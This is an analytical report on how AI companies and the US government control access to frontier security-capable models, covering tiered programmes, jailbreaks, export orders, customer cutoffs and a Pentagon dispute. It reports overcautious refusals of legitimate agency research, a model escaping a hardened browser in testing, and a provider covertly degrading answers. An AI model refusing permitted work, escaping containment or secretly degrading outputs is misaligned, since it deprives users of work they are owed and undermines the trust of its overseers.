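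Anthropic's approval covers only work on the partner's own systems unless Anthropic separately approves a service or product for customers. With that separate approval, a security firm can use Claude for a client, but its staff must operate the model and review the results before the client sees them. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers send their own prompts to these less restricted models. Such a product would be legal, but it would let many unknown people use the models through one approved account, as a relay does.

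Anthropic normally keeps prompts and answers from Mythos models for 30 days to look for misuse, although some customers are exempt. It limits the programme on Amazon's Bedrock platform because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety warnings. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a partner's access at its own discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### OpenAI's approach to GPT-6 Astra

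OpenAI started with a wider group of users. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which reduced refusals in security work for individuals who verified their identity through an automated process. In April, OpenAI added higher tiers, the top one offering GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained for security tasks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's much shorter list of partners. In August, OpenAI divided the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. It recommended Daybreak Blue for most defenders and reserved its specialised security models for Daybreak Red.

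OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

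OpenAI planned to release Astra to the public but limit its most advanced security functions to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would not name the testers, but a spokesperson said they included the US government and others who protect critical infrastructure.

Anthropic had withheld the whole of Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI withheld only some of Astra's functions. Most people could therefore use Astra for other work, but keeping them from the withheld functions now depended partly on the model refusing their requests. Unlike someone without a Mythos login, an ordinary Astra customer can try a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to detect misuse and applies stricter limits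 to accounts it considers risky. The company warned that these protections would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

OpenAI said in September that Daybreak Blue users would get Astra's advanced functions after the first testers. In late November, OpenAI was still working on that access, and only Daybreak Red customers got fewer refusals from Astra.

| Access | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
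|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | No access |
| Daybreak Blue | Reduced refusals | Standard safeguards | No access |
| Daybreak Red | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals | Only with separate approval |

Astra was also no longer OpenAI's strongest security model. On 5 November, the company introduced GPT-6 Cyber and offered it first to selected Daybreak Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that the new model outperforms Astra on most security tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. Blue users were still waiting for Astra's advanced functions when Red customers began to get the new model.

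### How OpenAI admits, monitors and removes users

To get access to Daybreak Blue, an individual must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a hardware security key (a small physical device used to sign in). Existing individual users had to meet the account-security requirements by 1 October to keep their access. Their accounts no longer accept passwords, so nobody can get in with a copied one. But an approved user can still send requests on somebody else's behalf.

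Organisations applying for access describe their security work and say where they will use the models. OpenAI weighs their identity, the intended use, the risks and how much they could strengthen the security of others. A large contract does not guarantee approval. Daybreak Red is open only to businesses and a few individuals granted exceptions, and it requires stronger verification.

Daybreak works only in the workspaces and projects OpenAI has approved, and an administrator has to switch it on. OpenAI can therefore tell approved security work from a company's ordinary use. It should also be able to withdraw Daybreak from one project without affecting the rest of the company's account.

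Monitoring has become stricter as the models have improved. OpenAI checks Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a running task. For GPT-6 Cyber, it added more identity and account-security requirements, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA. Approved customers must also connect from network addresses registered in advance, so a stolen key should not work from an outsider's computer.

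OpenAI admits in its application form for organisations that these measures will not prevent all misuse. The ordinary Daybreak rules forbid customers to resell access or build it into products for others, but OpenAI has a separate scheme that lets approved partners put its security models into their own products and services. This brings the models to defenders who could not use them on their own, but it also creates more places where a leak could happen and makes OpenAI rely on each partner to control that partner's staff and customers.

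### Who is left without the best tools

A company that chooses which defenders get the best model also influences which of them succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage in security, alongside talent and data. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners in Glasswing, sell security products. They could try Mythos Preview, partly at Anthropic's expense, while rivals that were not chosen had no access.

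HaystackID says organisations outside Glasswing face better-equipped attackers without access to Mythos Preview. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers complain Daybreak Blue's limits put them behind attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. How serious this disadvantage is depends on whether those models are better at security work than the version of GPT-6 Sol with reduced refusals that Blue users have.

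Anthropic had a practical reason to start with large companies and open-source maintainers. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a small bank benefits without having access to Mythos. But the bank still has to install the patch, and Microsoft cannot fix software that the bank wrote itself. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. This number comes from a survey of some of the partners and does not show how many of the flaws were repaired. OpenAI points out in its description of Daybreak that vulnerability reports protect nobody until somebody develops a fix and gets it installed.

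Both companies have since widened access. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within two days and accepts individual researchers. In August it brought Mythos 5 to more defenders through its Claude Security product and partners' tools. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic also promises $35 million in credits to organizations that help open-source projects. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

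OpenAI says advanced defensive tools "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", and has promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for smaller organisations such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits. The subsidy addresses the objection about cost better than the one about admission. Astra's standard safeguards still apply to a nonprofit with subsidised Blue access, and a freelance tester cannot apply for Red whatever the price.

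Anthropic's entry requirements also favour established firms. To get Red Team Access, a small testing company without a recognised accreditation or similar public record needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These conditions make it harder for a criminal to set up a convincing security company quickly, but they also exclude honest companies that have just opened. Existing Glasswing members keep access to the models they already use without a new review, according to Help Net Security.

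The tiers reduce the conflict between helping more defenders and preventing leaks. Anthropic can admit many people to Defense Access because a stolen login at that level is much less useful for an attack. The top tier allows no such compromise, so somebody has to decide whom to trust. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work. For now, Anthropic decides with the US government who gets Specialized Access, so a European company that tests power grids may need to pass a review involving Washington before it can use Claude for its most sensitive work.

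## A refusal by nationality: the US order on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block access to two models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's rules did not sort users by nationality, and the company switched both models off for everyone that evening.

### The order of 12 June

Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to a few Project Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak that got past some of Fable's safeguards. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to express concern, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

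Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, from a source at the company, that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

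In the letter, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", as Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### Why everybody lost access

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The identity checks it had introduced in April covered only selected users and accepted driving licences, which usually don't show citizenship.

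Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Checking the first 100 million would have taken more than three months at a million a day, which is a hypothetical and generous rate.

Business customers posed a harder problem, because Anthropic often can't see the end user. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a US company's foreign employees and contractors may reach a model through internal tools or automated workflows without logging in to Claude. Only the customer could tell them apart from its American staff, and it would need records of its employees' nationality and software to check each request against them.

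Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A filter that caught 99% of foreign users would still have let through 10,000 of every million, and each of them could have exposed Anthropic to punishment. Wrongly refusing an American carried no such penalty, so Anthropic had good reason to shut everyone out, even if it could have built a fairly accurate filter that afternoon.

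A total shutdown is also the easiest refusal to enforce. With no accepted customers left, nobody could impersonate one or resell an account. If Anthropic had kept Fable running only for Americans, relays would have had a reason to buy American accounts.

### Four tests and one user

A provider can sort users by where they connect from, where they live, their nationality or who owns their employer. Ana, a hypothetical engineer, is a Brazilian citizen living in San Jose on a temporary work visa. A firm in Shanghai owns 60% of her employer, and she uses Claude at her desk through the employer's account.

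| Test | Ana's position | Result | Evidence the provider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of connection | United States | Accepted | Internet address |
| Residence | United States | Accepted | Proof of a home address |
| Nationality, as in the June order | Brazilian, without US permanent residence | Refused | Passport and immigration papers |
| Ownership of the customer | Majority Chinese | Refused | Shareholder records |

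If Ana flies to Shanghai for a week, she fails the test of connection but still lives in San Jose. If she opens a private account, her employer's owner no longer matters. If she becomes a permanent resident of the United States, she stops being a "foreign person", though she is still Brazilian. Anthropic described the order as covering all foreign nationals, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the legal definition excludes lawful residents as well as citizens.

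Taken literally, the order also applied to some Americans. Lutnick required a licence for exports to any destination, so an American colleague of Ana's who used Fable on a business trip to Paris might also have needed one. A precise filter would have had to determine each user's location and legal status.

The difference between these tests affected Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic's regional rule did not exclude people in Canada, but the order did.

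The tests also differ in how easily a refused user can get round them. A user can change their apparent country in seconds with a VPN, while getting a new nationality usually takes years. But a refused person can also get round a nationality test by using an account that an American opens for them. The test can therefore refuse a harmless Canadian programmer and still admit a foreign intelligence officer who uses an American's login.

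### A licence requirement sent by letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules on what US companies may send abroad. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular export now needs a licence, with immediate effect. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter to Anthropic was not formally a ban, because the company could apply for a licence, but it made access without one illegal.

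Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the two grounds Lutnick cited. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other was a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

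The second ground is narrower than the order. Fear of Chinese or Russian military intelligence could justify keeping Fable from users linked to those services, but it doesn't explain why a Canadian developer needed a licence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern, but knows of no precedent for applying such a licence requirement to every foreign person worldwide.

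Officials may have chosen a nationality test more because of the law available to them than because of the danger. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so withdrawal would have been the logical request. Export law gave officials a quick way to restrict foreigners, and because Anthropic could not identify which users were foreign, it withdrew the model, as officials had asked.

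### Whether access to a model is an export

The central question in the legal dispute is what leaves Anthropic's control when somebody uses Fable. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's computers. BIS said in published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives neither the underlying technology nor the source code (the instructions that programmers write). In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

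The rules do cover some transfers inside the United States. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, or a "deemed export". This could apply to a foreign employee of Anthropic who handles Fable's weights, but it is much harder to apply to Ana, who sees only the model's answers. Rozenshtein adds that barring foreign employees could have kept Anthropic from using the researchers it needed to repair the safeguards.

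The government could argue that access to a model amounts to a release because a customer can distil the model. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes, with much work, reconstruct source code from the finished program that a computer runs, but the rules on deemed exports still exclude the finished program. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a release. The comparison is limited, because the scale of distillation from Claude shows that copying a model can be practical.

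A different theory treats dangerous answers as the export. The rules define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for making a controlled hacking tool might qualify. The government would then not have to show that the user received the model. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves, and most of their answers have nothing to do with hacking. Rozenshtein thought the government had a plausible legal framework, though he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard Law Review essay examines the letter's wording and calls its legal basis novel and uncertain.

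Legion asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to set the order aside, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its legal authority. The company called the harm to its business "existential". It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The court did not decide whether access is an export.

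### How access returned

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them companies and government agencies. The permission also covered the foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

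Access to Mythos 5 now depended on a person's employer instead of their nationality. If Ana had worked for a listed company, she could have used Mythos 5 despite her Brazilian passport. Anthropic no longer had to sort a partner's staff by citizenship, and the partner no longer had to keep its foreign engineers away from the model. But Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions, probably because a list of organisations is little use for a product meant for the general public.

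Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it stops that technique in over 99% of cases. The figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier stops other jailbreaks, and the classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests.

Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks the models "now presented", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports. Anthropic began restoring access the next day, after an interruption of about two and a half weeks.

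According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the system was already strong before the new classifier was added. Anthropic had also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, information about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Those promises may have mattered as much as the technical fix, but the government has not explained how much weight it gave to each.

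### The evidence on each side

A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sacks said the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix or withdraw Fable. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports another concern, that China could copy the model through distillation.

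Anthropic says the government had approved Fable's release and that the jailbreak was narrow. Its first statement mentioned only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On 30 June it acknowledged that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, which made the finding somewhat more serious than the first statement suggested. However, Anthropic reported that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

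If those tests are right, keeping Fable from foreigners did little to stop them from doing what Amazon had demonstrated. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. The government might reply that one successful bypass made others more likely, and that it could not wait to find out how dangerous they were. That is a reasonable argument for acting quickly, but outsiders cannot assess it without the government's evidence.

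Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter in which four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for that evidence. They also asked whether he had tested other companies' models against the same standard and what would persuade him to lift the order. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he said such letters did not require the review by several departments that licence applications receive. Skipping that review saves time in an emergency, but it also removes a chance for another department to question why Canadians are on the list.

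### Who should have the power to stop access

Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted the law to set out a "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" process. Amodei had called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders two days before the order, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted protection against political favouritism, a particular concern for Anthropic, which was already in court with the administration over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

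Such a process would help customers as well as providers. Legion could have planned for an interruption if it had known which findings would lead to one and how long a provider had to fix them. Anthropic could also have learned earlier from published criteria what the government expected. But a slow procedure would be dangerous if a jailbreak gave attackers something new, so the law would probably have to allow a short emergency suspension before the full review. Kessler told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

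Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who formerly worked at Google Brain, objected to Anthropic's power as well as the government's. Anthropic had restricted the use of Fable to build competing language models. At first, it secretly made the model's answers worse for users it thought were doing such research, and after protests it agreed to tell them. Ng thought Anthropic and the government had both shown they could cut people off from technology they had come to depend on. He accepted some limits on hacking and biological weapons but wanted more open research and alternatives that nobody else could switch off.

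His objection applies to some extent to every refusal of access. A provider that can close a relay's account can also close a competitor's, and a government can misuse a law meant to stop dangerous models against a company it dislikes. Publishing the weights removes the power to refuse access, including to a user who turns out to be dangerous. Rules on when a provider or government may refuse access would preserve the ability to stop such a user, though customers would have to trust whoever enforced the rules.

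A customer refused by Anthropic may be able to buy a similar model from OpenAI, but switching providers helps much less if the government restricts several leading companies at once. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners after the White House asked it to delay a broad release, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Even Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, warned that restricting access to the best American models could undermine the country's strategy.

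US allies had less influence over the order than American customers did. The order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models at the time. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American. European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington. According to RUSI, European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in June but did not discuss the order.

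*The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) argues that the order should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. The shutdown of American accounts and officials' attention to one jailbreak support this reading. But a hospital in Paris that loses its model has the same problem whether or not Washington meant to harm it. RUSI thinks such interruptions will strengthen Europe's efforts to develop its own models. A government that runs a home-grown or published model on its own computers can keep using it after a US order, but it may have to accept a less capable model and pay for the machines.

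## Ending access for a large customer: Cursor, the Pentagon and an Israeli military unit

A provider that refuses one named customer already knows who the customer is, so it doesn't need to check passports or search for relays. But the customer may reach the same model through another company, buy a competitor's model, or retaliate. OpenAI faced the first two problems in 2026, when it gave notice to the programming tool Cursor. Anthropic faced retaliation after it refused the Pentagon two uses of Claude. Microsoft disabled services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry in September 2025, after journalists discovered a use that Microsoft had missed.

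### Why OpenAI gave Cursor notice

Cursor is a code editor that buys access to AI models from several companies and lets its users choose among them. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end the contract and proposed shutting off access on 12 November.

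OpenAI explains in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It cites the conduct of two companies that SpaceX now owns. After Musk bought Twitter, it broke a contract with OpenAI, and Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms by distilling its models.

OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of anything and praised its team, but the purchase had put Cursor under the control of a company that builds competing models. Fortune reported that SpaceX said in June that its AI division had been training a model jointly with Cursor for several months. So while Cursor was receiving answers from OpenAI's models on behalf of its users, it was also helping its future owner develop a competing model.

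OpenAI could cancel its contract with Cursor because it had a change-of-control clause, which lets one party cancel when the other gets a new owner. Without such a clause, OpenAI might have had to prove a breach or wait for the contract to expire. The clause is also easier to apply than Anthropic's general ownership rule, since OpenAI could identify a $60 billion takeover without tracing shareholders through several companies. However, the clause gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel, so it had to decide before it could see how SpaceX, the new owner, would treat the contract. It judged SpaceX by its record instead.

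OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. This helped programmers who needed time to switch, but it also left SpaceX plenty of time to distill the models already in Cursor, had it wanted to, since a large campaign can collect millions of answers within two weeks. Withholding future models from Cursor probably protected OpenAI more, because a copy of an old model soon falls behind.

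Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, objected that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" for its business, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. His complaint has some force, because OpenAI competes with Cursor through its programming tool, Codex, which it recommended to the users it was about to cut off. Either concern about its terms or a wish to win customers would have led OpenAI to the same decision.

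### How Cursor's users could keep OpenAI's models

OpenAI planned to end its contract with Cursor but still let programmers use its models inside the editor. On a help page, it listed several ways to do so. A programmer could enter a key from a personal OpenAI account and pay OpenAI's API prices, or install the Codex extension. Cursor's *Bring your own API key* also lists keys from Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock, and IBTimes Australia reports that both cloud platforms also offered access to OpenAI's models.

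These routes would have changed who paid OpenAI, but in most of them SpaceX would have remained an intermediary. Cursor explained in its September 2025 documentation that requests made with a user's own key still passed through its servers, where it assembled the final prompt.

| Route to OpenAI's models | Who holds the account | Requests pass through Cursor's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's built-in models | Cursor | Yes |
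| User's own OpenAI key | The user | Yes |
| User's key from a cloud company | The user, with the cloud company | Yes |
| Codex extension | The user, with OpenAI | Probably not |

If Cursor still worked this way in November 2026, letting users supply their own keys would not have resolved OpenAI's concern about distillation. SpaceX could have seen the answers on their way to the user, and the user's contract with OpenAI would not have stopped SpaceX from keeping them. The change would still have helped OpenAI apply its usual limits to each programmer's account and close one without affecting the others. A key from Bedrock would have helped OpenAI less, because Amazon promises not to share its customers' prompts with model developers.

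According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*, a user's own key also would not support some features, including autocomplete, cloud agents and Cursor's command-line tool. A ChatGPT subscription does not include API credit, so subscribers would have had to pay for that separately. Many programmers would probably have found it easier to select another model from Cursor's menu. Truell said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, which suggests that most users already preferred other models.

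### The extension and the new agreement

On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of ending it. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that the company set no new deadline. On 2 December, OpenAI announced an agreement to keep its models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra models.

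The agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, and OpenAI also improved its own safeguards. OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies. Neither has explained the protections, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI can now detect distillation through the editor or has only received a firmer promise. A promise alone would be weak protection, since OpenAI had accused this group of companies of breaking earlier promises.

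The threat to leave may have helped OpenAI obtain better terms, because SpaceX had just paid $60 billion for a product that attracts programmers partly by offering a choice of models. But OpenAI also had reasons to settle. According to Clubic, TechCrunch guessed that OpenAI did not want to lose a popular sales channel before its stock-market listing, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data-centre capacity to OpenAI. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for such capacity. Nobody has confirmed that these interests decided the matter, but they show how hard it can be for one large AI company to refuse another that is also its customer, supplier and competitor.

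### Anthropic's refusal of two military uses

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides later failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic was willing to keep the Pentagon as a customer but insisted on assurances that nobody would use Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

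Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained on CNBC in November 2026 that Anthropic's terms also ruled out managing a battlefield and developing weapons, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He may have meant Anthropic's general terms rather than the ones it offered in the negotiations. A ban on developing weapons would exclude much more of contractors' work than a ban on weapons that act alone.

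Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports, citing Al Jazeera, that in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Anthropic to remove the restrictions and the company refused. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the Pentagon had also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders for national defence.

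Amodei called the threats contradictory, because the label implied that Claude was a danger and using the Act would have implied that it was essential. The Act could have forced Anthropic to supply the Pentagon, while the label would stop the Pentagon and its contractors from buying. It was unclear whether the Act could make a company retrain a model or give up a contract term. Ordering a factory to deliver tanks sooner doesn't change the tanks it makes, but an order under the Act would have required Anthropic to offer a product it had chosen not to sell.

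After Anthropic refused two uses, the government responded by excluding the company. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. On 3 March, Hegseth formally barred the company from the supply chain for Pentagon contracts (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

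### What Anthropic could see or stop

A provider can't enforce a ban on particular uses unless it knows what the customer is doing. This is already difficult when a bank reaches Claude through Google's cloud. It is harder on classified networks, which are separated from the public internet and open only to people with security clearance. A provider can't watch requests on such a network from its own offices or cut off an account there.

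The government at first claimed that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, the version of Claude for government customers, after delivering it. The government later dropped that claim in court, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). If Anthropic could not change the running model, it probably could not have switched it off during an operation either. The judges still found it significant that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. But on an isolated network the customer normally decides whether to install an update, so sending updates would have given Anthropic little control over a customer that wanted to keep the old version.

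Anthropic could instead train the model, before delivering it, to refuse certain requests. These refusals work without a connection to Anthropic, but they depend on the request, not on how the answer is used. Suppose someone gives Claude a photograph and asks it to mark the military vehicles. An analyst may want the result for a report, or a weapon may use it to pick a target. The request can be identical in both cases, so the model can't reliably permit one use and refuse the other.

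Trained refusals can also block permitted work. According to Steptoe, the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The government used the refusals cited in the case to argue that Claude might also refuse in the middle of a military operation and cause deaths. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that Anthropic later resolved those refusals.

The contract is Anthropic's remaining means of enforcement. The government also showed that Anthropic had objected to a potential Pentagon operation because it would violate the terms of use. Anthropic could object only because it knew about the operation in advance, and it can't enforce a contract term against an operation it doesn't know about.

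Contractors make enforcement harder. A defence company can build Claude into software it supplies to the military, so that Anthropic deals only with the contractor. Even if the contractor wants to honour Anthropic's terms, secrecy rules may forbid it to describe how the military uses the software. An audit by people with security clearance could solve part of this problem, but the military would have to agree to it.

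Outsiders can conclude little from the reported military uses of Claude. Adevărul, again citing Al Jazeera, reports that US forces used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used it to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. Neither report establishes that the military used Claude for one of the two purposes Anthropic had refused, though the second does show that the Pentagon kept relying on Anthropic while trying to remove it as a supplier.

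### Two rulings on the supply-chain label

Hegseth used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and the company challenged them in separate courts. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled against the government on the first law. She found that the government had acted to make a "public example" of Anthropic, violating the company's right to free speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second law.

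The results differ partly because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the first law concerns sabotage or interference by an "adversary", while the second covers the same conduct by "any person". The Washington majority concluded that the second law does not require hostile intent. It held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit what the military could do, even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second law also required malice.

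The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. The Washington majority found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term. The second explanation is about as worrying for providers, because a company can avoid public arguments with the government but can't refuse a military use without rejecting a term that permits it.

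The Pentagon has a reasonable case for not using Claude in combat. A commander needs equipment that works when ordered, and a supplier that reserves the right to object adds uncertainty. But the Pentagon could have addressed much of that concern by ending its own contract and buying another model, without also excluding Claude from contractors' work. The government justifies the exclusion by arguing that a contractor's product may bring the same restrictions into military systems without the Pentagon's agreement. The appeals court accepted that no milder measure was available, and treated Hegseth's failure to follow the required procedure before the exclusion as harmless.

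National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling could turn a law usually associated with hostile or compromised suppliers into a tool against American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October, when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it said the decision would put US companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

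On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to reconcile with the attention the ruling has received from contractors' lawyers. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample for such a prediction.

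The San Francisco ruling blocks the exclusion under the first law, and the Washington ruling leaves the exclusion under the second law in force. According to Mondaq, contractors do not have to remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer gives a specific written instruction. The Pentagon had set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all activities involving Anthropic. But when Michael was asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said it did not do so for war or supply-chain activities, which leaves room for other uses. He had also told CNBC in May that officials across the government were dealing with Anthropic's Mythos model as a separate national security matter, so the government was evidently not ready to give up the company's best security model.

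### Microsoft and the recordings of Palestinian phone calls

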